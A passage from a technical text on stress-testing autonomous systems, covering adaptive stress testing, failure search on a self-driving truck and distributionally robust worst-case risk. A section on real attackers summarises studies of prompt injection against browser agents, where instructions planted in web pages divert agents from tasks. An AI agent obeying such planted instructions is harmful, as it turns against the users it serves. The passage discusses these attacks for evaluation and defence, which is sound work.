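where h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 160 vertically, the value at that moment is 60, so they are safe by 60 feet. At 450 and 70 feet it is −30, and they have broken the rule. Horizontal distances usually vary much more than vertical ones and can dominate the result, so testers may need to rescale them.

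The simplest search changes a situation slightly and keeps the change if it lowers the objective. It can get stuck at a near miss that no small change turns into a crash. *Simulated annealing* avoids this by sometimes accepting a change that raises the objective, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the objective values measured so far and uses it to choose the next test, which helps when each simulation is slow. If the tester can observe the simulator's state at every step, they can also use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses each disturbance in response to what has just happened.

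The search can stop at the first failure. If it finds none, the tester needs another stopping rule, such as stopping when the tests cover the possible situations well enough. One measure of coverage is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. This works when a few numbers describe a situation, but not for long drives, because ten possible values at each of 200 steps give 10²⁰⁰ possible drives. Testers can instead track which states the system has reached, and stop when further tests add hardly any new ones. It is harder to judge how safe a system is after a search finds no failures than to decide when to stop searching.

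### Looking for the most likely failure

Falsification often finds failures that hardly matter. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any autopilot to avoid a crash. Its method, *adaptive stress testing*, therefore looks for the failure that the environment is most likely to produce.

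A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbance xₜ at each time step t, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another vehicle. Its total reward for a run is

Σ log p(xₜ) − (a penalty if the run ends without a failure).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The penalty for a safe run usually grows with how far the system was from failing, which guides the program before it has found any failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends making the penalty so large that even a very unlikely failure gets a higher reward than a safe run.

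Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They received the software as a finished program and could not see its internal state, so the search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. These seeds were enough to replay and extend any promising encounter.

They also developed a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely situation in which one fails and the other does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. The differential version is useful for finding what a new system has made worse, but it can't rank two systems, because it could find situations in which only System A fails and others in which only System B does.

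Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and a search can miss it. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the tree search used in earlier work.

### How the weight on likelihood sets severity

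The tester can also give more severe failures a higher reward and choose how to weigh severity against likelihood. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that combines the two.

In an invented example, a search can find two crashes of the motorway car. A high-speed crash requires a close cut-in, a burst of sensor noise and a sudden downpour, and has a probability of 1 in a billion. A low-speed crash follows an ordinary close cut-in and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tester gives them danger scores of 20 and 5, then subtracts λ points for every factor of ten by which a situation's probability is below 1. The high-speed crash then scores 20 − 9λ and the low-speed one 5 − 4λ. A safe drive with a danger score of −10 and a probability of 1 in 10 scores −10 − λ.

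| Weight λ | High-speed crash | Low-speed crash | Safe drive | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | −11 | High-speed crash |
| 4 | −16 | −11 | −14 | Low-speed crash |
| 6 | −34 | −19 | −16 | Safe drive |

The search returns the high-speed crash if λ is below 3, the low-speed crash if it is between 3 and 5, and the safe drive if it is above 5. In the last case the tester sees no failure, although the car and the possible situations are the same. A tester who reports the failure found but not the weight λ leaves out the setting that determined how severe the test was.

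Another way to limit severity is to penalise unreasonable behaviour directly. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained surrounding cars to interfere with a tested car. Cars trained only to interfere may learn to drive straight into it, so the researchers added a penalty for breaking traffic rules, with an adjustable weight. The penalty requires no estimate of probabilities, but it can allow very rare manoeuvres that are legal and discourage common ones that are illegal.

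### A search on a commercial truck

Most tests of these methods have used simple driving programs that crash fairly often. Researchers from Stanford and the truck developer Torc Robotics tested a harder case, the planner of a commercial self-driving truck (Warner, Eddy et al., *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, July 2026). In their simulations, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the only disturbance was an error in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

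Plain sampling from the assumed sensor noise produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. By the zero-failure bound, the collision rate under that noise is below about 0.15%. A simple driving model often used as a baseline crashed in 40.1% of its runs.

The researchers then trained two kinds of search for 1,000 runs each and tested each on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of its test runs. The other method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, caused nine collisions. It trains a generative model on noise patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause collisions, so it does not estimate how often the truck crashes.

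The nine collisions may be more informative. The average log-probability of the noise was −1,491 in the collisions from diffusion-based sampling and −2,870 in those from adaptive stress testing. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap corresponds to a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability. Part of the gap may come from differences in how long the runs lasted, since the log-probabilities add up until the collision. Even so, adaptive stress testing found far less likely failures than diffusion-based sampling did, although it is designed to find the most likely one. Nearly all of its failures also followed one pattern, and it sometimes added noise that did not make a collision more likely.

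The researchers also varied the penalty for ending a run without a collision, training the search for 300 runs at each setting:

| Penalty | Runs that ended in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

A larger penalty makes likelihood matter relatively less, as a smaller λ does in the example. With larger penalties, the search generally caused more collisions and used less plausible noise. The pattern is uneven, which is unsurprising given the short training.

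Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. They attributed the other five to the planner. The division is debatable, because the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. A planner that had braked earlier might have avoided some of the four.

The likelihoods also depend on a noise model that the researchers did not fit to a real sensor. They chose it to represent the largest errors that a safety specification might allow, with a typical error along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. The model draws a new error at each time step, so a steady error in one direction is extremely unlikely, but a badly calibrated sensor could produce one. Some failures that are very improbable under the model might therefore be plausible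 on the road.

### Whether any order of testing is best

All these searches assume that looking in the right places first will find failures sooner. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness...*, argue that this assumption fails for a wholly unknown system. They consider testers who choose from the same set of situations but try them in different orders, without repeating any. Their theorem is

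Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂), summed over all possible systems f,

where T₁ and T₂ are two ways of choosing the order, m is the number of tests and g is any sequence of results. Averaged over all possible systems, every order is equally likely to produce any given results, including an early failure. A sophisticated search does no better than picking situations at random.

For example, suppose a system either passes or fails in each of three situations, dry road, light rain and heavy rain. Of the eight possible systems, four fail in whichever situation the tester tries first, and two of the remaining four fail in whichever comes next. If all eight are equally likely, the tester has a 50% chance of finding a failure with one test, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. The order of the tests makes no difference, and the tester can't use earlier results to predict later ones.

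The theorem depends on this *uniform prior*, the assumption that every possible system is equally likely. Weng and colleagues present it as the meaning of "black box", a system the tester knows nothing about. Most engineers use the term to mean only that the tester can't see inside the system. A tester who can't see inside an autopilot still has good reason to think it is more likely to crash in heavy traffic than on an empty road.

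Such knowledge removes the equality. Suppose the tester knows that any system that fails on a dry road also fails in light rain, and any that fails in light rain also fails in heavy rain. Only four of the eight systems are then possible. If they are equally likely, trying heavy rain first finds a failure in three of the four cases, while trying the dry road first finds one in just one. Similarly, hard situations are the right place to start with both A and B because both are assumed to fail more often there.

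The proof also assumes that the results of different runs are independent, which is not quite right for long runs. If two drives differ only in their final second, they test almost the same behaviour, so even a tester who knows nothing about the system would do better to avoid such near-duplicates.

Weng and colleagues accept that real systems are not complete black boxes. Cars can't accelerate arbitrarily or move sideways, so the theorem does not apply to the paper's own driving experiments. They see the successes of adversarial testing as evidence that testers had useful knowledge, not as counterexamples to the theorem. A search that works well on one system may therefore work badly on another if the knowledge it relies on does not carry over.

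In simulated tests of Cassie, a two-legged robot, one of two walking controllers was especially vulnerable to pushes from behind and to the left, while the other had a different weak side. A tester who began with the first controller's weak side would find its failures quickly but waste tests on the second.

### When a harsher test misses a failure

A controller can respond differently to small and large forces, so a robot that survives a strong push may still fall after a weaker one. With one of its controllers, Cassie stayed upright after a sideways push of 20 newtons while slowing down at 0.2 metres per second, but fell after one of 10. Starting with the strongest pushes, though it seems natural, therefore does not rule out failures under weaker ones. Warner and colleagues expect a truck whose sensor errors stay within the specification to be at least as safe as their tests indicate, but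 this argument is weakened because smaller errors are usually, not always, less dangerous.

Weng and colleagues therefore propose comparing how aggressive tests are by their *safe sets*, rejecting both disturbance size and failure rate as measures. A test's safe set consists of starting states from which the system avoids failure and stays within the set, except in at most a small share ε of runs. One test is more aggressive than another if its safe set lies entirely inside the other's. A starting state that is safe under the more aggressive test is then also safe under the milder one, up to the allowed error.

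To check a proposed safe set, the tester starts runs at random points inside it and counts how many in a row stay there. If 917 do, the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound gives 99.99% confidence that at most 1% of runs leave the set.

They tried the definition on programs that drove a simulated car behind another car, using five ways of controlling the lead car. A program that could change lanes failed in 3.9% of runs when the lead car kept a steady speed, and in 16.4% when the lead car followed a hand-designed routine of changing lanes and then braking. The failure rate was highest, at 40.7%, when the lead car was controlled by a neural network that had learned to cause collisions.

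From 31.5% of the starting states, the tested program was safe against the hand-designed driver but not against the learned one. But from about 7%, it was safe only against the learned driver. In one of these cases, the lead car began 10 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling much faster than the tested car. The learned driver cut in and braked too early, which gave the tested car time to stop. The hand-designed driver waited longer and caused a crash.

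Neither safe set contains the other, so by this definition neither test is more aggressive. Passing a harsher-looking test implies passing a milder one only if the harsher test exposes every failure the milder one can. A tester who drops the mild tests after a system passes the harsh ones may miss failures in ordinary situations, like System B's.

The definition is hard to apply in practice. Mapping a safe set takes many more runs as the number of variables grows, and the driving study used only four variables. The set also depends on which systems the tester tries, so a ranking of tests may not hold for a new system. For a chatbot, it is unclear what the starting states would be.

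### Systems that face real attackers

Attackers look for what works against a system, so the nominal distribution p depends on the system itself, unlike weather, which does not change in response to a car's weaknesses. A test in which an adversary adapts to the system models use under attack without exaggerating it.

Attacks adapted to the system under test can reveal far more failures than fixed ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on browser agents, which read web pages and carry out tasks for users. An attacker can divert these agents from their tasks by placing instructions in a page. Most of the attacks in the study came from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The attacks succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed unchanged. When the researchers revised them in response to each agent's behaviour, the average success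 rate was about 79%, and the highest was 95%.

The low figure is valid but narrower in scope, since it indicates how the agents would cope with attacks already in circulation, which may have been written for other agents. The high figure indicates how they would cope with an attacker who can watch a particular agent fail and try again. Which figure better predicts harm in use depends on how many attackers can do this and how many attempts they make. For these systems, the tester sets the severity of the test by choosing the attacker's knowledge and budget.

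The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on agents protected by various defences. On one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones.

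A fixed attack can be a harsher test than an adaptive one. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded less often than a fixed one, mostly against weak defences. Those defences failed to stop the fixed attack, which was a blunt command. The adaptive attacks were subtler and less effective at getting the agent to obey. The test also required every adaptive attack to be newly written, which ruled out reusing the blunt command. A real attacker could use whichever worked, so a tester should try both on each target and count the more successful one.

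## The worst case over a bounded set of distributions

A tester who doesn't fully trust the nominal distribution p can work out how high the failure rate could go if actual use differed from p by a limited amount. This is the *worst-case risk*, the highest failure rate under any distribution q in an ambiguity set Q:

worst-case risk = max Σ q(x) · F(x), over all q in Q.

The size of the set, often called its radius, determines how severe the test is. At a radius of zero, the set contains only p, and the worst-case risk is the nominal failure probability, which is 1.1 per million for System A and 2.1 per million for System B. If the set is unlimited, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the situation with the highest F(x), and the worst-case risk is 1,000 per million for A and 100 per million for B.

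Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Later researchers saw it as a compromise between planning for a single distribution, which can go badly wrong if that distribution is slightly off, and planning for the worst possible situation, which is often far too cautious. Most of this research is about finding the best decision or training a model. A tester has an easier task, because the system is fixed and only the worst distribution has to be found.

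The worst case doesn't depend on how plausible each distribution in the set is. Testers have reason to use it because they rarely have trustworthy probabilities for how conditions will change. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to ambiguity aversion, the common preference for betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over one with an unknown mixture, but the fact that people have this preference doesn't show that testers should share it.

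### The worst subpopulation of a given share

In the simplest kind of set, the tester picks a share α and supposes that future use could consist of any part of expected use that makes up at least that share. This is equivalent to the condition

q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every situation x,

so no situation can become more than 1/α times as common. To find the worst case, the tester ranks situations by F(x), takes the worst α of them and averages their failure rates. In finance this average is the *conditional value at risk*:

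CVaR = min over η of [η + (1/α) · Σ p(x) · max(F(x) − η, 0)].

The best value of η is the failure rate that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search for one number.

Suppose α is 10%, and every hard situation is equally hard for a given system, as is every ordinary one equally easy. The share of hard situations can then rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. With η set to the failure rate in ordinary situations, the worst-case risks per million are

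A: 0.1 + 10 × 0.001 × 999.9 ≈ 10.1,

B: 2.0 + 10 × 0.001 × 98 ≈ 3.0.

A is safer in expected use, but its worst-case risk is more than three times B's. The ranking reverses once the hard share can pass about 0.21%, which happens when α falls below about 47%. A tester who considers only subpopulations of at least half of expected use would still choose A.

### Limits on the total change

The *Kullback–Leibler ball* limits the total change in the distribution instead of the change in each situation's frequency. It contains every q for which

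Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ r.

A rare situation can become hundreds of times more common in this set if most others hardly change. The worst case again reduces to a search for one number. Kuhn and colleagues give an inequality that holds for any bounded function f:

Σ q(x) · f(x) ≤ Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Σ p(x) · exp(f(x)).

Setting f(x) to F(x)/λ and multiplying by λ gives an upper bound on the failure rate under q, for any positive λ. The lowest of these bounds is the worst-case risk:

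worst-case risk = min over λ > 0 of [λr + λ · log Σ p(x) · exp(F(x)/λ)].

The worst distribution weights each situation in proportion to p(x) · exp(F(x)/λ), so its weight rises smoothly with the failure rate.

In the running example, a radius of 0.014 lets the hard share reach 1%, which gives the same results as the worst 10% subpopulation. A radius of only 0.00046 lets the hard share reach 0.21%, which is enough to reverse the ranking. Making every situation hard takes a radius of 6.9. These numbers have no obvious everyday meaning, so the radius is harder to discuss with non-specialists than a share of users.

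A related set, based on the chi-squared divergence, shows why A loses its lead. It limits Σ p(x) · (q(x)/p(x) − 1)² to at most δ. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that if only the shares of predefined groups can change and δ is not too large,

worst-case risk = nominal failure rate + √δ · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the failure rate across the groups. For A this is 1.1 + 31.6√δ per million and for B it is 2.1 + 3.1√δ. A starts lower but rises ten times as fast, because its failure rate differs much more between ordinary and hard situations. The lines cross when δ is about 0.0012.

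### Situations missing from the records

All the sets so far only reweight situations that already have some probability under p. If p consists of logged drives, no radius can add a drive that nobody has recorded. The *Wasserstein ball* can. It treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the cheapest way of reshaping p into q. If moving one unit of probability from situation x to situation x′ costs c(x, x′), the set contains every q that the tester can reach at a total cost of at most r. The worst-case risk is

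min over λ ≥ 0 of [λr + Σ p(x) · max over x′ of (F(x′) − λ · c(x, x′))].

Suppose a car crashes whenever another vehicle cuts in at 5 metres or less. In the records, 2% of cut-ins leave a gap of 6 metres and the rest leave 20 metres. None of them causes a crash, so reweighting them gives a worst-case risk of zero at any radius. With distance measured by the change in the gap, a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1 centimetre gives a worst-case risk of 1%. The worst distribution moves half of the 6-metre cut-ins one metre closer and leaves every other cut-in unchanged, so the average move is 1 centimetre.

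*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a statistical reason to prefer a Wasserstein ball. If situations vary continuously, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite set of records never contains the true distribution, whereas a large enough Wasserstein ball contains it with high confidence. However, according to *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020), a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any situation at a finite distance, so it also admits impossible situations. The tester also has to define the distance between situations. This is easy for a gap in metres, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two conversations.

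Another option is to limit how far each individual input can move:

worst-case risk = Σ p(x) · max F(x′), over all x′ within distance ε of x.

Machine-learning researchers use this set to study *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly to mislead a model. In the cut-in example, the worst-case risk is zero if each gap can shrink by up to 90 centimetres and 2% if it can shrink by a metre. Unlike the Wasserstein ball, this set limits the change to each input separately, so the tester can't change one input less in order to change another more. It suits an attacker who can alter every input a little, or a sensor with a known maximum error. It does not cover a change in what people use the system for. Angell and colleagues ran a rough version of this test for language models when they took the worst of 25 rewordings of each harmful request.

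### When the worst case adds nothing

Hu and colleagues prove that when each situation either always passes or always fails, a worst-case test over a Kullback–Leibler ball or similar set always ranks systems in the same order as a test on expected conditions. The worst distribution moves weight from passes to failures, and how much it can move depends only on the nominal failure rate. The system with the lower nominal failure rate therefore also has the lower worst-case risk, until both systems' worst-case risks reach 100%.

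This affects the running example if the failures come from certain situations that always fail, rather than from a small risk in every situation. A tester who reweights each situation separately can then pick out exactly the situations that fail.

| What the tester reweights | Limit | A, per million | B, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and ordinary situations as groups | Worst 10% | 10.1 | 3.0 |
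| Each situation separately | Worst 10% | 11 | 21 |
| Hard and ordinary situations as groups | Radius 0.014 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Each situation separately | Radius 0.014 | 2,100 | 2,300 |

The reversal therefore depends on the assumption that hard situations can become more common as a group while the mixture within each group stays the same. Without that assumption, the worst-case figures are higher but add no information about which system to choose. They can also be useless as measures of risk. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, point out that a classifier with 80% accuracy has a worst-case error rate of 100% over subpopulations that make up 20% of the whole, because one such subpopulation consists entirely of its errors.

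Hu and colleagues therefore propose that users sort the data into groups and let only the groups' shares change. On the standard adult dataset, they compared a classifier trained in the usual way with one trained to be robust to changes in the shares of the two classes. The usual classifier had a lower error rate in expected conditions (15.3% against 18.7%) but a higher one under the worst class shares within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5 (30.4% against 19.1%). This is a real example of the reversal between A and B, although the robust classifier had the advantage of being trained for the same kind of shift as the test used.

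### Fixing some variables and shifting others

Often only one part of p is in doubt. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may treat the same kinds of patients as the hospital that supplied the data but order blood tests far more often. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator examine such a change alone. The evaluator divides the variables into *immutable* ones, z, whose distribution must stay the same, *mutable* ones, w, whose distribution given z can change, and the rest, v. The nominal distribution is then

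p(v, w, z) = p(v given w, z) · p(w given z) · p(z),

and only the middle factor changes. The method finds the subpopulation of a chosen share with the worst average result, on the condition that z is distributed in it as in the full data. When the researchers let all of a diagnostic model's input variables shift together, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the original. When only test orders could shift, the ages stayed the same.

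They applied the method to models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients held out for evaluation. They treated demographics and disease status as immutable and the ordering of a laboratory test as mutable.

A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% subpopulation also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to its estimated accuracy on that subpopulation. This is encouraging, since a worst-case estimate only has to be a lower limit and this one was close to the actual accuracy. But it is a single comparison between hospitals in the same network, and an evaluator who knew nothing about the second hospital would have had no reason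 to choose 39%.

In the worst subpopulations the method found, a test order was less closely linked to having sepsis, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely rather than selectively. A second model, trained to be stable under changes in test ordering, was significantly more accurate than the first when Subbaswamy and colleagues compared each on its own worst 10% or less. However, only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. These results are therefore weak evidence about missed cases.

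The method only reweights recorded events, so data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care. Estimates for small subpopulations also need a lot of data, because their variance grows roughly with the square of 1/α. The machine-learning models used to predict the loss may smooth over small regions where the system does very badly, which makes the estimated worst case too mild.

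### A certificate for subpopulations

It can be hard to decide in advance how small a subpopulation to protect. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the evaluator set the highest acceptable average loss instead. They then find the model's *certificate of robustness*, α*, which is the smallest subpopulation share for which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. A model with an α* of 5% performs acceptably on every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the data, as defined by the evaluator's chosen attributes.

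If the highest acceptable failure rate is 5 per million, A's certificate is about 20% and B's is about 3.3%, so B is the more robust system. If the limit is 2 per million, A's certificate is about 53% and B has none, because B fails too often even in expected use. Using the certificate means choosing an acceptable failure rate instead of α, and that choice can also determine which system looks better.

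To compute a certificate, the evaluator needs the average loss for each combination of attributes, such as age, race and medical history. The data contain only individual losses, so Li, Namkoong and Xia train a second model to predict the average and then correct the estimate for that model's errors. They argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' version of this correction wrongly ignores errors in the cut-off η. The practical effect may be small, because the true cut-off minimises the formula, so small errors in it barely change the result.

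Li, Namkoong and Xia tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, on data from 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models, both on average and on subpopulations as small as 5% of patients, which supports choosing the simpler model. But every model's loss on the worst 5% was up to six times its average loss. A developer who only compared the models with each other could easily miss this.

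Their most useful experiment checks whether worst-case results predict later performance. They compared four models that classify land use from satellite images, first on images from 2003 to 2013 and then on images from 2016 to 2018. The table shows average losses, which are higher when a model gives the correct class a low probability.

| Model | 2003–2013 | 2016–2018 | Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
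| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

A developer who went by average loss on the older images would have chosen DenseNet IRM. On the worst subpopulations of those images, CLIP WiSE-FT did best, and it also had the lowest loss and highest accuracy on the later images. A developer using the worst-case test would therefore have chosen the right model without any data from the later period. The evidence covers only four models on one dataset, and the researchers included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found such models robust.

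### Absurd populations

Critics object that the worst distribution in a set is often one that could never occur. Thams and colleagues give an example with simulated data in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A model predicts who is sick from the test result and from whether a doctor ordered the test. If the evaluator keeps the proportion of sick patients fixed and selects the 20% of patients on whom the model does worst, every healthy patient in that group has been tested and no sick patient has. No hospital would treat only such patients, although the data include them, since 27% of the healthy were tested and 27% of the sick were not.

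The reply is that evaluators can restrict the set to changes that make sense. Thams and colleagues describe each change by a few parameters, such as a general rise or fall in testing and an extra change for sick patients. They then look at the worst case, rule out whatever is unrealistic and repeat:

| Change allowed in testing | Worst case found | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original data | 75% |
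| Any | All healthy patients tested and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any general change, with a limited extra change for the sick | Nobody tested | 50% |
| Only a general change, with testing falling by at most 20 percentage points | Fewer tests for both groups | 69% |

The model and the data stay the same, so the estimate rises from 16% to 69% only because the evaluator's judgement about what could happen changes.

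A structured set depends on the tester's judgement about which changes to allow. Thams and colleagues warn that if the allowed changes leave out an important real one, the worst case will be too optimistic and create false confidence. Suppose a tester lets only the time of day shift for Systems A and B, and hard situations are equally common at all hours. The share of hard situations then stays at 0.1% in every distribution in the set, so A looks safer however large the set is. Repeated revisions add another risk, because a developer who can reject any worst case as unrealistic can keep narrowing the set until the system passes. Evaluators should therefore record why they excluded each change.

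Structure doesn't remove statistical errors either. In another experiment, Thams and colleagues tested a model that classifies gender from computer-generated faces. They looked for the small change in attributes, such as baldness or glasses, that would harm the model most, and described the change by 31 parameters. When they searched by reweighting the data, the model's estimated accuracy under the worst change they found was 82.1%, but its true accuracy was 88.9%. When the set of allowed changes was five times as large, the estimate was 13.0% and the true accuracy 59.6%. A search for the lowest estimate tends to select changes whose estimates are too low by chance, which can cause false alarms. Finding the change with a different approximation and using reweighting only to evaluate it reduced the error for the larger set to about two percentage points.

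A tester can also average performance over a few chosen shifts instead of using the worst case. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the movements of road users, scores robustness this way. One unrealistic population can't dominate such an average, but the average may hide a shift under which the system fails badly if the system handles the others well.

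## Deciding how far from expected conditions to go

A tester who looks for the worst case over a bounded set of distributions has to decide how large the set should be. For Systems A and B, the decision depends on whether hard situations could make up more than about 0.21% of use, because above that share B has the lower worst-case risk. The table applies four rules for setting the limit, using invented inputs.

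| Rule | Input | Largest hard share allowed | Lower worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the true distribution with 95% confidence | 100,000 records | 0.12% | A |
| | 4,000 records | 0.26% | B |
| Allow changes as large as past ones | Largest past rise of 80% | 0.18% | A |
| | Largest past rise of 150% | 0.25% | B |
| Allow what the records could not easily rule out | 100,000 records | 0.13% | A |
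| | 4,000 records | 0.27% | B |
| Allow whatever passes a plausibility threshold | 3 standard deviations | 0.16% | A |
| | 6 standard deviations | 0.22% | B |

Under every rule, a different input can reverse the ranking, although neither system has changed.

### Covering the true distribution

Records are only a sample, but the distribution that produced them probably lies close to them. The usual statistical approach is therefore to make the set of test distributions just large enough to contain that distribution with a chosen confidence. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) describes this as the typical procedure. For example, a tester with 4,000 records, four of them hard, can be 95% confident only that the true share of hard cases is between 0.03% and 0.26%.

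The size of the set also depends on how finely the tester classifies situations. With n records sorted into m kinds, the standard large-sample approximation for the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball is

r ≈ c/(2n),

where c is the value that a chi-squared variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. With two kinds, hard and ordinary, c is 3.84. A tester with 100,000 records then gets a radius of 0.000019, far below the 0.00046 at which the ranking of A and B reverses. Now suppose the tester splits the ordinary situations into 100 kinds. This raises c to 124 and the radius to 0.00062. The worst distribution can use the whole radius to raise the hard share, which reaches 0.23%, and B comes out ahead. The records are the same as before.

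Wasserstein balls have a similar problem. With d variables, where d is at least 3, the radius that guarantees coverage shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many records.

One remedy is to cover only what matters for the decision. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that for a single problem, a set can give a high-confidence guarantee even if it contains the true distribution with less confidence. The comparison of A and B depends only on the hard share, so a confidence interval for that share is enough, however many kinds of ordinary situation the tester distinguishes.

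Another remedy is to reshape the set. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu compare a forecasting model's predictions with outcomes not used to train it. For each outcome, they compute the probability the model gave to that value or a lower one. If the model is right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the model has underestimated how often high outcomes occur. The method uses this pattern to move the set's centre and change its distance measure, so that a smaller set can still contain the true distribution. In simulations and a study of power outages, it led to better decisions than ordinary Wasserstein balls. The theory covers only outcomes described by a single number.

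A Wasserstein ball limits only the total change to a distribution, so in the worst case all of that change can be concentrated in the region where it does the most damage. Papagoudis and Boskos give each region its own limit, and compute these limits so that the resulting set of distributions contains the true one in a chosen share of trials. For a car, day and night driving could have separate limits. In their simulations, this could give better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball, but they leave a mathematical guarantee for a limited number of records to later work.

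None of these methods accounts for changes after the records end. A set of this kind shrinks towards p as records accumulate, and it would exclude a hard share of 0.25% even if the next release were about to raise the share to that level.

### Allowing changes as large as past ones

To allow for later changes, the tester can look at how much conditions have changed before. The tester takes a series of datasets from different years, sites or releases, measures the distance between each dataset and the next, and sets the limit at the largest distance or at a high percentile.

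The confidence this gives depends on the number of past changes. If the next change is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, the chance that it exceeds all n earlier ones is

1/(n + 1).

With nine past releases, the limit has a 10% chance of being too low, and the tester needs 19 to reduce that chance to 5%. Having millions of records from each period does not reduce it. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared two hospitals, which provide only one such change, so a limit based on it would have a 50% chance of being too low for the next hospital.

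The measured changes also include sampling noise. If each period has 10,000 records, about ten of them will be hard, and chance alone will make that count at least double or halve from one period to the next more than 10% of the time. A tester who takes the largest of many such changes will set the limit too high.

The closest 2026 work comes from finance. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network on past forecast errors for 20 American shares to set a new radius each day, larger when the market is volatile. Guo aimed for a radius that would exceed the forecast error 90% of the time, but it did so on only 76% of 515 test days. Guo attributes the shortfall to the training also rewarding good investment results and a small radius. When Guo removed the part of the training that compared the radius with past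 errors, the radius collapsed and did not exceed the forecast error on any test day.

Guo's investor could reasonably give up some coverage for better returns, but a developer who tunes the radius partly for good results weakens a safety test of their own system. Guo suggests restoring strict coverage after tuning with *conformal calibration*, which ranks errors on held-out data by the same reasoning that gives 1/(n + 1).

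That reasoning fails when the next change is of a new kind, such as when a chatbot that only wrote text becomes able to operate its users' computers.

### Allowing what the records could not rule out

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study how to make decisions with a model that may be wrong, set the limit by asking which alternatives someone could have mistaken for the model. Suppose an analyst has n records and must decide whether they came from p or from an alternative q. The analyst picks whichever makes the records more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking wrongly when both are equally likely beforehand:

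½ · P(analyst picks q, given p) + ½ · P(analyst picks p, given q).

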